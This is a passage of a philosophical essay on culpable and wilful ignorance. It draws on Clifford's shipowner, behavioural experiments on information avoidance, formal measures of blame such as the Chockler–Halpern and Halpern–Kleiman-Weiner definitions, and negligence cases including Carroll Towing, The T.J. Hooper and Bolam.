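One of the owner's reasons, the ship's record, was real evidence, so he could mistake what he was doing for thinking. Suppose that before he considers the record, the probability of rot is 0.1, and that a rotten ship sinks on 40 per cent of voyages, as before. If she had been rotten throughout her last five voyages, the probability of her surviving them all would have been 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. Her record would then reduce the probability of rot to a little under 0.01. At that probability he need not repair her, but he should still pay for an inspection, which is worth its price whenever the probability of rot is above 0.0026. Her record is also no evidence about rot that set in after her last voyage,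 and the storms she survived, which the owner counted only in her favour, are a reason to expect wear.

Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound and made this voyage and many more safely. He says the owner would be no less guilty, since he "would only have been not found out". On this view, the owner's guilt does not depend on whether the ship was in fact sound. An objectivist would say that sending out a sound ship was not wrong, however badly the owner reasoned. Clifford is persuasive about the risk the owner took with other people's lives, which was the same in both versions. But he cannot mean that the owner is guilty of the same thing in both, because in the second version nobody dies.

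Clifford also considers the objection that the owner was wrong to send the ship out, but not wrong to believe what he did. He partly agrees. Even a man who cannot help being certain can choose to have the ship examined, so his conviction does not release him from the duty to investigate. On this view, the owner who puts the probability of rot at 0.002 must have the ship surveyed, even though by his own estimate he should not pay for it. But Clifford thinks the belief must be condemned along with the act, because a man who already holds a belief, or wants to, cannot investigate it as fairly as one who is in doubt.

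He then concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Matthew Arnold was among the paper's critics, and William James answered it twenty years later in "The Will to Believe". A person can side with them about beliefs that endanger nobody and still agree with Clifford about the ship.

### Avoiding evidence, discounting it, and keeping others quiet

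An agent can also avoid looking at the evidence. In Clifford's other example, a society of agitators on an island accuses a religious group of stealing children from their families. A commission finds that the accused are innocent and that the agitators could easily have obtained the evidence of this had they looked. The agitators sincerely believed their charges, but they had relied only on their own prejudice.

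Clifford's shipowner mainly discounted evidence he already had. In *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, Spiekermann (2013) distinguishes beliefs about what an act will do from beliefs about which norms apply to it, and points out that people can bend either kind to suit themselves. A shipowner might admit that his hull is doubtful but persuade himself that every owner in the port sails ships like it, so nobody could expect more of him.

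An agent can also arrange for other people not to tell him about risks. Suppose a shipowner tells his manager to get the ship out by Friday and not to trouble him with details, or dismisses a carpenter who brings him bad news. His workers soon learn to say nothing, and he can truthfully claim that nobody warned him.

However, the carpenters' silence should not reassure the owner. Suppose a carpenter who was free to speak would be as reliable as a surveyor who misses one rotten hull in five. His silence would then reduce the probability of rot from 0.1 to about 0.022, as a clean survey did earlier. But if the carpenter would keep quiet whatever he saw, his silence leaves the probability at 0.1. An owner who has stopped the reports and then takes comfort from their absence has also misread his evidence.

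In a 1994 article on culture and responsibility, the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams revived an old name for such behaviour, *affected ignorance*, by which she means choosing not to know what one can and should know. She argued against the idea that people raised in a slaveholding society, for example, could not have known that slavery was wrong. In her view, people who seem unable to see a wrong are often refusing to examine a practice that benefits them. Aquinas had already said that someone who stays ignorant in order to sin more freely is not excused by that ignorance, and criminal law has a related doctrine of wilful blindness.

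### Why a convenient model may fail to excuse

Perhaps the owner has no excuse because his model misstates his own evidence. If his papers support a probability of 0.03 and he believes 0.002, we can hold him to 0.03. This standard requires no theory about his motives, and Clifford's phrase about the evidence "before him" suggests it. But it does not work well for people who avoid evidence. An owner who has never let a surveyor aboard or asked anyone about the hull may have only evidence that supports his confidence. The standard also makes wishful thinking no worse than a slip in arithmetic. A clerk who arrives at 0.002 by misplacing a decimal point has misstated the evidence just as badly as the owner, but few people would blame him as much.

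Clifford's other reason for his verdict is that the owner "knowingly and willingly worked himself into that frame of mind". The owner's model does not excuse him, on this explanation, because he is to blame for how he acquired it. The same is true of the man who kept the surveyor away and the one who silenced his carpenters. How many cases the explanation covers depends on what such blame requires. Clifford's owner only thought that *perhaps* he ought to have the ship overhauled. That may not be enough on the regress argument, a strict form of what Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, calls *volitionism*, so even he might escape blame. The requirement is too strict if a man can avoid blame by stifling his doubts before they become a judgement.

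This explanation is harder to apply to a person who did nothing to produce the model. Suppose the owner's son grew up in the firm, where everyone has always said that old ships are the safest. The belief suits him, but he did not have to suppress any doubts to acquire it. Clifford saw this problem in people brought up from the cradle with a horror of doubt. He asks who made them sin, which moves at least some of the blame to their teachers.

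We might instead say that the son would have asked questions if the crew had mattered to him. Wieland calls this view *attributionism*, which holds that people are culpable whenever their ignorance is due to a lack of moral concern. It explains why self-serving ignorance seems worse than the clerk's slip. But people also deceive themselves about those they love. A father who cannot bear to think that his daughter is seriously ill may persuade himself that her cough is only a cold, and put off calling a doctor. He cares about her, yet he seems at least partly to blame if she gets worse. Clifford's owner, too, watched the ship leave with "benevolent wishes" for the passengers. One could reply that real concern would have led both men to find out. But if concern just means taking proper care to find out, it no longer explains why they should have found out.

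Of these explanations, blame for how the agent produced his model best fits Clifford's shipowner, because he had a doubt that an inspection could have settled and he got rid of the doubt instead. This explanation does not determine what probability he should have used, which depends on the evidence he had or ought to have had. His lack of concern bears mainly on how much to blame him. We can test whether convenience shaped his model by imagining his interests reversed. If he had been buying the ship, he would probably have wanted a survey, and he would not have accepted the seller's assurance that Providence looks after emigrants.

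### Bias that the agent cannot see

The shipowner in Clifford's example remembers having doubts, but many people with convenient beliefs don't remember any. Spiekermann thinks that people often handle information in self-serving ways unconsciously, though systematically.

An experiment by James Konow, which Spiekermann describes, shows how this can happen. Participants each stuffed ten envelopes. In every pair, one person received a credit of 55 to 75 cents per letter and the other 25 to 45 cents, and Konow told them that the difference was arbitrary. The person with the higher credit then divided the pair's joint earnings, and kept 59 per cent on average. Next, the same people divided money between two strangers who had received the same credits, with nothing to gain themselves. Once participants whose choices did not fit the theory were excluded, 39 per cent still favoured the stranger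 with the higher credit. People in a control group, who had never divided money in their own interest, split it equally. Some participants seem to have come to believe that the person with the higher credit should get more, a rule that had benefited them, although Spiekermann allows that they may merely have identified with the stranger in their own position.

People also misjudge what others will accept. In an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, a proposer could offer to split $10 equally, keep $8, or toss a coin between the two, which would give the proposer $6.50 on average. The coin toss was considered fair by 81 per cent of proposers and 51 per cent of receivers, but proposers guessed that 76 per cent of receivers would consider it fair. An owner might also be sincerely wrong in thinking that his sailors are content with old hulls.

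An agent may be blameless for a bias he is unaware of, at least on theories where blame requires a knowing fault somewhere in the bias's history. He cannot choose to stop a process he does not know is happening, and he may examine his conscience honestly and find no sign of it. This is a good objection to treating every convenient belief as affected ignorance.

The owner may still be to blame for acting on the belief. Most adults know that people tend to believe what suits them, and he knows that he will save money if the hull is sound, so he has reason to ask someone with no financial stake in the answer. He can do this without detecting his own bias, just as a forgetful person can write a list without knowing what she will forget. Spiekermann defends this kind of duty to inquire on the ground that it leads to better outcomes.

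The reply remains strong when everyone the agent could ask shares the bias. Spiekermann notes that people can keep biased beliefs much more easily when all their peers hold them too. The son who asks around the firm will hear that old ships are the safest, and he may not know he needs to ask elsewhere.

### People who decline free information

In most real cases, we cannot tell whether someone avoided information because it was unwelcome or because getting it was a nuisance. In 2007, Dana, Weber and Kuang designed an experiment in which getting the information took only a click. One participant, the dictator, chose between two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and an anonymous receiver $1, and option B paid each of them $5. When dictators could see these payments, 74 per cent chose B, the fair option.

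Other dictators saw only their own payments. They knew there was an even chance that the receiver's payments were the other way round, so that A would give the receiver $5 and B would give $1. They could find out by clicking a button. Spiekermann reports that 44 per cent did not click, and 86 per cent of those took the $6. Of those who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the receiver's, only 25 per cent took the $6.

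Taking the $6 without knowing the receiver's payment is not in itself selfish, because both options are then worth $3 to the receiver on average and the $6 option pays the dictator a dollar more. But a fair-minded dictator who looked first could make sure that the receiver got $5, and would give up only 50 cents on average to do it, so the fault lies in not looking. Likewise, an owner whose evidence supports sailing over repair is at fault for not having the hull inspected when that was possible.

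Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that people might avoid the click because it took effort, delayed their payment or required them to act when they could do nothing. They ran the experiment with 54 college students. Dictators had to open one of two paper folders, so looking took the same effort as not looking, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. The results were much the same, though with so few participants the exact percentages mean little.

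*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, gives the best overall estimates. Forty per cent of participants avoided easily obtainable information about how their choices affected others, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when they were given it. Linh Vu gives the underlying percentages in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

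| Study | Fair choices when the other's payment was shown | Declined to look | Fair choices when looking was optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, Weber and Kuang | 74% | 44% | 37% |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 53% | 22% |
| Vu, for SPSP (22 research projects) | 55% | 40% | 39% |

(The fair choices in the table are from games in which the two players' interests conflicted.)

Not everyone who fails to click is avoiding information. Grossman and Hua think inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizeable part of this ignorance (*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, 2025). In 14 of the published studies, they found ignorance rates from 16 to 73 per cent. Some researchers, including one group working with Norwegian participants, found no effect. A few people seem to avoid information to keep themselves from being tempted away from a generous choice.

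Whether people stay ignorant depends heavily on the default. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that 45 per cent of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to become informed, 25 per cent when they had to click either way, and only 3 per cent when they had to click to stay ignorant. Inertia may not explain most of this ignorance, since according to Grossman and Hua, people readily overcome the default when their ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice. Many people seem willing to use an excuse that takes no effort, but few will go and get one. An owner who never orders a survey is doing what many people would do, whereas one who sends back a surveyor's report unopened is unusual.

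Vu looked for evidence of motive by comparing people who chose to see the information with people who received it without asking. Those who chose to see it made the altruistic choice 7 percentage points more often. If people stayed ignorant only because they were distracted or confused, the two groups should have been equally generous. So some of those who did not look at it must have been less generous to begin with.

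If 55 per cent of all participants would share when told the facts, and 62 per cent of the 60 per cent who looked did share, then roughly 45 per cent of those who stayed ignorant would have shared had someone told them. This estimate is rough because it treats averages from many experiments as though they came from one group. It suggests that somewhat more than half of the ignorant would have taken the $6 anyway, so by Aquinas's test their ignorance did not cause their choice and cannot excuse it. For the others, ignorance did make the difference. Those who stayed ignorant because knowing would have led them to share have no excuse either, while those who were simply distracted have some excuse.

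Some participants may instead have been wrong about morality. Spiekermann and Arne Weiss suggest that some people think fairness norms require sacrifice only when the harm is certain. Such people have made a moral mistake about risk and are not hiding anything from themselves when they don't press the button. If the Asymmetry Thesis is right, their mistake is a worse excuse than ignorance of the receiver's payment would have been.

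### How observers judge people who looked away

*A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews how people assign blame for wilful ignorance. It introduces the review with a 2018 exchange in which Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook should have been aware that Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data, and Senator Richard Blumenthal called this "willful blindness". Across the studies covered, observers blame wilfully ignorant people more than those who are ignorant by accident, but less than those who knew. This resembles the Moderate position that culpable ignorance partly excuses.

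Kirfel and colleagues propose three mechanisms behind these judgements. One is *epistemic inference*, in which observers conclude that someone who avoids information already suspects what it would show. In studies they review, participants thought that wilfully ignorant agents had known more about their involvement in a crime, and had more strongly expected a bad outcome, than agents who were ignorant by accident. A rough idea of possible wrongdoing is enough for blame, and one study found that the suspicion does not have to be reasonable.

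Observers make a *counterfactual inference* when they ask what the agent would have done with the information. In an experiment by Kirfel, Xenia Bunk and others, a chief executive launched a harmful product without knowing of the harm. When he had chosen to remain ignorant, participants thought it more likely that he would have launched the product even if he had known of the harm. When the experimenters told participants what he would have done, whether his ignorance was deliberate had less effect on how much they blamed him. Observers also blame people less for avoiding information that was expensive to get, since the expense is another explanation for avoiding it.

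The remaining mechanism is a *personality inference* about the agent's motives and character. In one study, participants expected wilfully ignorant defendants to steal when given a chance to divide money, and expected unsuspecting defendants to share it equally. In another, observers held ignorant people less responsible for a bad outcome if those people had shown that they wanted to know.

These inferences are often sensible. On the rough calculation above, people who did not look were less likely to share than those who looked, about 45 against 62 per cent. Observers are therefore right to draw some conclusion about what people who did not look would have done, but they should not treat it as certain, since almost half would have shared. The epistemic inference is different because it casts doubt on whether the agent was ignorant at all. If the owner secretly suspected that the hull was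 rotten, we should judge him by that suspicion, and there is less ignorance to excuse. The studies also show only how people do assign blame, and observers can misread a busy or timid person as callous.

### ExxonMobil's two models

Organisations can hold one model internally and offer another to the public. Ockenfels and Werner found similar behaviour on a small scale in an experiment with 701 members of the public, run through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*. Each dictator had either €1,000 or €3,000 to divide with a receiver. When receivers would not learn which, 7.6 per cent of dictators with the larger sum gave exactly €500, as if they were sharing the smaller sum equally, compared with 2.6 per cent when receivers would find out. These dictators knew how much they had and were managing what the receivers believed about it.

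The oil company ExxonMobil is a much larger case. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes published a study in *Science* of the global warming projections that the company's scientists had reported since the late 1970s. They found that most of the projections had accurately predicted later temperatures, and that the projections were about as good as those of academic and government scientists. They contrasted this with the company's public statements, which had stressed the uncertainty of climate models. ExxonMobil replied that people who claim the company knew are wrong in their conclusions.

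The accuracy of the projections does not by itself show what the company was entitled to believe when its scientists made them. As with Clifford's ship that arrives safely, a forecast can come true although the evidence for it was poor, and a company may reasonably doubt a forecast that turns out to be right. The agreement with outside scientists is better evidence, because it suggests that the projections were in line with the best work of their time. The company could answer that it therefore knew nothing that others did not, which would be a fair reply to a charge of hiding a unique discovery. But it would not excuse telling the public that the models deserved less trust than its own scientists' results supported.

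It is also unclear what "the company knew" implies about any particular person in it. An executive who had read and understood the projections cannot plead ignorance. One who had read only the company's public statements may sincerely have believed them, but he had colleagues who could have told him more, and his position is close to that of the shipowner who left the papers about his hull unread in his desk.

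## How much does blame change with the choice of world model?

How much we blame an uninformed executive depends on which world model we hold him to. Some computer scientists have proposed definitions that quantify blame, partly so that machines can reason about it. The amount of blame is always calculated relative to a world model, so one can keep the act the same, change the model, and see how much the blame changes.

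### Responsibility and blame as numbers

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern start from a *causal model*, a set of variables with equations that show how some depend on others. In the shipowner's case, two background variables could be whether the hull is rotten and whether the weather is bad enough to sink a rotten ship. The other variables could be whether the owner sends the ship out unrepaired and whether it sinks. The ship sinks if the first three conditions all hold, and otherwise stays afloat. To test whether the owner's choice caused a sinking, one supposes that he repaired the ship, keeps the background variables the same, and works out whether it still sinks. It stays afloat, so his choice was a cause.

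This test fails when an outcome has more than enough causes. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single voter could have changed the result, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused it. Chockler and Halpern therefore also count an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some changes to other variables, subject to conditions that exclude spurious causes. The act's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of changes needed, or 0 if the act did not cause the outcome. In the 11–0 election, five other people must switch sides before any remaining vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every winning vote is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1.

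Halpern (2014) admits in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that the formula is naive. He mentions 1/2ᵏ as one alternative, which would give each of the eleven voters 1/32. He also cites experiments suggesting that people consider how many ways an act could have become decisive. None of this changes the result for the ship, because repair alone would have saved it, so *k* is 0.

Degree of responsibility depends on what actually happened, whatever the agent knew. *Degree of blame* brings in the agent's ignorance through an *epistemic state*, which consists of the situations the agent considers possible before acting and a probability for each. It is a world model that also includes what causes what. One works out how responsible the act would be in each situation and takes the average, weighted by probability:

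blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation.

Suppose ten excellent marksmen fire at a prisoner and kill him. One rifle holds a live bullet, the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. The man with the live bullet has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but if each thinks any of the ten rifles is equally likely to be the live one, each has blame 1/10. A marksman who has the live bullet but is certain he has a blank has responsibility 1 and blame 0, even if he became certain by refusing to look in the chamber.

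### What the doctor knew, should have known and found out

Chockler and Halpern discuss this difficulty using the example of a doctor who treats a patient with a drug that has dangerous side effects for people with high blood pressure. The patient dies of these side effects, which the doctor had never heard of. Relative to what he knew, his degree of blame is 0, because in every situation he considered possible, the drug would not kill the patient.

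A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known about the drug's side effects, which are well documented in the medical literature, and should therefore have checked the patient's blood pressure. His blame is quite high relative to what he should have known. It is also likely to be higher relative to what he believes after the death, since he will then think it more probable that the drug was the cause. Chockler and Halpern cite the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who note that different legal theories have treated each of the three epistemic states as relevant to responsibility: what the doctor believed before treatment, what he should have known, and what he believes after the death.

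"What he should have known" can refer to more than one model, because the doctor was ignorant both of how the drug works and of his patient's condition. Suppose, with invented figures, that one patient in four has high blood pressure, and that the drug kills all of them and nobody else. A doctor who had read the literature but not checked the patient's blood pressure would have blame 0.25, while one who had done both and still prescribed the drug would have blame 1. The lawyer needs to establish a duty to test as well as a duty to read, because three-quarters of the blame depends on the test.

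Hindsight has a more extreme effect on the shipowner. His example assumes that sound hulls never sink, so when he hears that the ship has sunk, he learns that its hull was rotten. His blame is then 1, even if he had put the probability of a sinking at 0.0008 when it sailed. Halpern suggests that people should use their earlier beliefs when deciding whether to act, and their later ones when considering their blame for what has happened. The second suggestion is doubtful if blame is meant to measure fault, because once the owner knows everything relevant, his degree of blame equals his degree of responsibility, and his earlier ignorance does not reduce it.

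### What it would have cost to do better

Chockler and Halpern's measures leave out how hard it would have been to avoid the harm. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a measure that includes this. In the paper's example, Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life, so he does nothing and Tom dies. Tom would have lived if Bob had acted, but people do not usually blame someone for refusing to sacrifice their own life.

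Let *a* be what the agent did, *a*′ something else the agent could have done, and *c* the expected cost of each. Let δ be the amount by which *a* makes the harm more probable than *a*′ would have, or zero if it does not make it more probable. The *degree of blameworthiness* of *a* for the harm, relative to *a*′, is

δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*.

The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives. *N* must be larger than the cost of any available act, and whoever applies the measure chooses it based on how much cost should matter. If Bob's death has a cost of 1,000 and *N* is 1,010, his blameworthiness is 10/1,010, or about 0.01. If *N* is 100,000, cost hardly matters and his blameworthiness is 0.99.

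Sailing raises the probability of sinking by 0.4*r* compared with repairing first, where *r* is the probability of rot. Repairing first costs 200 more (in thousands of pounds). If *N* is 10,000, the shipowner's blameworthiness for the loss of the ship is 0.4*r* × 9,800/10,000, which is 0.392*r*.

| Standard | *r* | Increase in the probability of sinking | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
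| The agent's beliefs | 0.002 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| The agent's evidence | 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| The evidence he should have had | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.039 |
| The best knowledge available to anyone | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.118 |
| The facts | 1 | 0.4 | 0.392 |

For sending the same ship on the same voyage, the owner is 50 times more blameworthy when judged by the evidence he should have had than by his own beliefs, and 500 times more when judged by the facts. An owner who has never thought of rot is not blameworthy at all when judged by his own beliefs, because his model contains no situation in which rot sinks the ship.

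The other choices in the calculation matter much less. Any *N* above 400 reduces the owner's blameworthiness by less than half. Reducing it much further requires setting *N* barely above 200 and treating a repair bill roughly like Bob's death. Adding the option of an inspection also changes little. An inspection costing 10 is usually a cheaper way for the owner to avoid the harm than immediate repair, but at *r* = 0.1 having that option raises his blameworthiness only from 0.0392 to 0.0399.

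These figures are better for comparing models than for deciding whether the owner did wrong. If he could not have had the ship inspected, sailing was the best choice on his evidence at *r* = 0.03, yet the formula still gives him a blameworthiness of 0.012. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is also fully blameworthy, on this measure, for the one death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that some people would prefer to call this person "responsible" rather than blameworthy. They treat intention separately, since this person does not intend the death.

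### Whose probabilities go into the formula?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think an agent should sometimes be judged by probabilities other than his own. They would judge a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings by the probabilities he would have had after reading them. This is sensible, but their formula does not require it, since it works equally well with any probabilities.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, consider a drunk driver blameworthy even if he thought it perfectly safe to drive, because they do not find that belief acceptable. Their definition takes an epistemic state as input "without worrying about whose epistemic state it is". A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could therefore agree on the formula and on every fact about the ship, and still arrive at 0.039 and 0.0008. To settle their disagreement, they would have to argue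 about what the owner ought to have found out.

Asking what a reasonable person would have believed may not produce a single number either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect people to disagree about a reasonable person's probabilities, and they suggest studying the use of a set of probability measures instead of a single one. If reasonable estimates of *r* ranged from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, the owner's blameworthiness would range from 0.039 to 0.118.

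Sometimes holding agents to better-informed beliefs would not increase their blame, because their beliefs were already correct. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each correctly thinks it very likely that ten others will overfish, so each overfishes too, and the fish die out. Each has a blameworthiness close to 0, because he reasonably believed that his own restraint would change almost nothing.

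Friedenberg and Halpern instead compare what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating, and they treat the difficulty of coordinating as a mitigating factor. They divide the group's blame using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that gives each member the average of what he adds to the group, taken over every order in which its members could join. If the fishermen could easily have coordinated, the group's blameworthiness is close to 1, and each of 100 identical fishermen has about 0.01.

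### Answering for the risk itself

Other researchers define blame in formal logic, where an agent is either to blame or not. In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao (2018) hold an agent to blame for a harm only if the harm happened and the agent knew how to prevent it. In their example, a truck's brakes have failed as it nears a junction. The driver of an approaching car can slow down or accelerate. She knows that one of these will avoid a collision, but not which, because she does not know the truck's exact speed. She slows down, and they collide. Under this definition she is not to blame, although accelerating would have prevented the collision. A self-driving car that slowed down after receiving the truck's speed by radio would be to blame, because it would have known that accelerating would prevent the collision.

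Ignorance excuses the driver because she did not know which act was safe. The shipowner knew that repairing the ship was safe, since repair makes any hull sound. Under this definition, he is to blame if the ship sinks, whether he put the probability of rot at 0.002 or 0.3. The definition is too strict for everyday risks, because a careful driver who has an accident also knew that she could have prevented it by staying at home.

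In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) allow an agent to be responsible for creating a risk even if no harm follows. They compare this with offences of endangerment, such as leaving a gun where a child can reach it. In one of their examples, a patient has a 60 per cent chance of dying if untreated, and treatments A, B and C reduce this to 55, 30 and 10 per cent. No treatment is certain to prevent death, so under a definition like Naumov and Tao's the adviser is never responsible, even for choosing A. In another example, a self-driving car has a 0.001 per cent risk of an accident at its current speed. Speeding up raises the risk to 0.005 per cent, and stopping in a car park removes it.

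Gladyshev and colleagues express three notions of responsibility for risk in their logic:

| What the agent is responsible for | Choices of treatment that count | Choices by the car that count |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding a fixed threshold of risk | A and B, if the threshold is 10% | Speeding up, if the threshold is 0.001% |
| Not making the risk as low as possible | A and B | Speeding up and keeping the same speed |
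| Raising the risk above its starting level | None | Speeding up |

The second notion suits the adviser but is too demanding for the car, which would have to stop. The third suits the car but lets the adviser choose A. Thresholds avoid both problems if one can find the right number. Gladyshev and colleagues point out, however, that the law on endangerment usually does not specify one. They regard the logic as their main contribution and let the choice of notion depend on the setting.

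On all three notions, the agent must have known of an act that would keep the risk down, but need not have known how great a risk he was taking. The shipowner can therefore be responsible for the risk of sailing even if he was sure there was none. The size of that risk again depends on the model. If we treat the hull's condition as a fact hidden from him, the risk is 0.4 with a rotten hull and zero with a sound one. If we treat it as a matter of chance, with a 0.1 probability of rot, the risk is 0.04. Clifford thought that an owner with no right to trust his ship was just as guilty if it turned out to be sound. On the chance model, that owner took a risk and is responsible for it, but on the hidden-fact model he took none, because the hull was sound.

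## What knowledge does negligence law expect of a defendant?

A formula for blame works with any world model, but the judge or jury in a negligence case must choose one. The claimant wants compensation for harm that the defendant carelessly caused, so the dispute is about who pays, and only indirectly about who deserves blame. Courts compare the defendant with a *reasonable person*, an imaginary figure of ordinary prudence whom English judges used to call "the man on the Clapham omnibus". In the Queen's Bench Division case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), Mr Justice McNair told the jury that negligence means doing something a reasonable man in the circumstances would not do, or failing to do something he would.

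Lawyers usually describe the reasonable person as a standard of conduct, but a court can't decide what he would have done about a risk without first deciding what he knew about it. A prudent shipowner with good grounds to think a hull sound would send the ship to sea, but would keep it in port if he had heard that hulls of that age often rot. Courts therefore have to give the reasonable person a model of the world as well as prudence, and many of the leading cases concern what belongs in that model.

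### Honest bad judgement

In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a farmer stacked hay close to his neighbour's cottages. People warned him over several weeks that the stack might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. He made a kind of chimney through the hay as a precaution, but the stack ignited anyway and the fire destroyed the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement and should not be liable for being less intelligent than other people. The court rejected this argument. Chief Justice Tindal said that a standard based on each person's own judgement would vary as much as the length of people's feet, and he required the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

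Menlove's case was a poor test of this rule, because he had been warned of the risk, and "I will chance it" suggests that he had some idea of it. But the rule also covers someone who sincerely sees no danger. McNair applied it to doctors 120 years later, when he accepted that a personal belief in a technique is no defence unless it has reasonable grounds.

The rule therefore excludes the first of the five standards, the agent's beliefs. An owner who has persuaded himself that the probability of rot is 0.002 cannot use that figure in court. Judges make some allowances for personal characteristics. For example, they compare a child with an ordinary child of the same age, and they do not expect a blind man to see. But they make no allowance for an adult who is slow or overconfident.

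### The Hand formula, and whose P it contains

The best-known attempt to state the standard in symbols is in *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Before moving another barge nearby, the master of a tug sent a deckhand and a harbour master to check the *Anna C*'s ropes. They did it badly, and the *Anna C* and five other barges broke loose and drifted down the river until a tanker's propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours and later made up a story to explain his absence.

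The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was also at fault, because nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the gravity of the injury if it does (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is negligent if

*B* < *PL*.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that a bargee must be able to go ashore at times. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

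Hand's *P*, read literally, does not fit the case he was deciding. The court found that the deckhand and the harbour master would have ignored any protest from the bargee, so his presence would not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, but it would have made a damaged barge less likely to sink. *PL* therefore makes more sense as the expected harm that a precaution would prevent, which is close to what Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure when they compare an act with an alternative.

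Like their measure, the formula can be used with anyone's probabilities. For the shipowner, *B* is 200 and *L* is 10,000 (in thousands of pounds), so he is negligent in not repairing the ship if *P*, the probability of sinking, is above 0.02. *P* is not that high based on his own beliefs or his papers, but it is based on what others in the trade would have told him. If he could have had the hull inspected, he is negligent based on his papers alone.

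Hand did not say whose *P* he meant, but his reasoning strongly suggests an estimate that an owner could have made beforehand from facts about the harbour. The harbour was busy with wartime traffic and the January days were short, so it was not "beyond reasonable expectation" that someone would handle the barges carelessly. The court did not ask whether this owner had made such an estimate, or try to find out how often barges actually broke loose.

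### A whole trade can be behind

Fifteen years earlier, in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand had considered whether people can rely on the common practice in their trade. Two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale came up the next day, and each tug lost a barge.

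The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts at 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. Neither tug received them, because the only radios aboard were the masters' own sets, which did not work. The masters of four other tows had put in at the breakwater, and those who testified had received the morning forecast, or a similar one, of increasing winds. The evening forecast was worse, with winds "becoming fresh to strong". The master of the *Montrose* said he would certainly have put in if he had heard a report like that.

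The tugs' owner argued that radios were not yet standard equipment. Hand replied that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must have the last word on what is required. He did not need this famous remark to decide the case because, as he noted, there was no custom. One line equipped its tugs with radios, and the others left the matter to their crews.

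The court treated the masters as if they had heard a forecast that they never received. It first held that tugs with such unwieldy tows needed a working radio, which was cheap, fairly reliable and the only way to learn of some dangers. It then asked what the masters would have heard on the radio and what prudent masters would have done in response. This last step resembles Aquinas's test, because the lack of a radio mattered only if hearing the forecast would have changed the voyage.

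By the same reasoning, a court need not accept the custom of Mona Simion's port, where no shipowner asks about old hulls and the sailors no longer expect it. Hand later cited an 1843 decision that held a schooner's owners liable for leaving her unattended in Provincetown harbour, although everyone there did so. But custom is still relevant. In the barge case, the Second Circuit left open whether custom should decide if a bargee had to be aboard at night.

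### Doctors and the opinion of other doctors

English courts have given the medical profession more freedom than Hand gave tug owners. John Bolam, who suffered from depression, had electro-convulsive therapy in August 1954. The doctor, Allfrey, gave him no relaxant drug, and nobody restrained him beyond supporting his shoulders and jaw. The convulsion drove the heads of both thigh bones through his pelvis. Nobody had warned him of the risk of a fracture.

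Competent doctors disagreed about all of this. One witness for Bolam used relaxants in every case and said he had had no fractures since he started doing so. The hospital's consultant put the risk of a fracture at one in 10,000 and thought that relaxants carried a risk of death. He knew of eight deaths at the hospital after the treatment. At least five of those patients had been given relaxants and one had not. Nobody had better figures, but these are weaker evidence than they look, because the hospital gave relaxants only to selected patients, such as those with arthritis or a recent fracture, who may have been frailer to begin with.

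McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jurors did not have to decide which practice was better, and they found for the hospital. The Queen's Bench Division applied this test to require "the ordinary skill" of a competent specialist, rather than the skill of a man on a bus or the highest expert skill. But McNair added that a doctor cannot obstinately go on operating without antiseptics once substantially all informed opinion opposes it.

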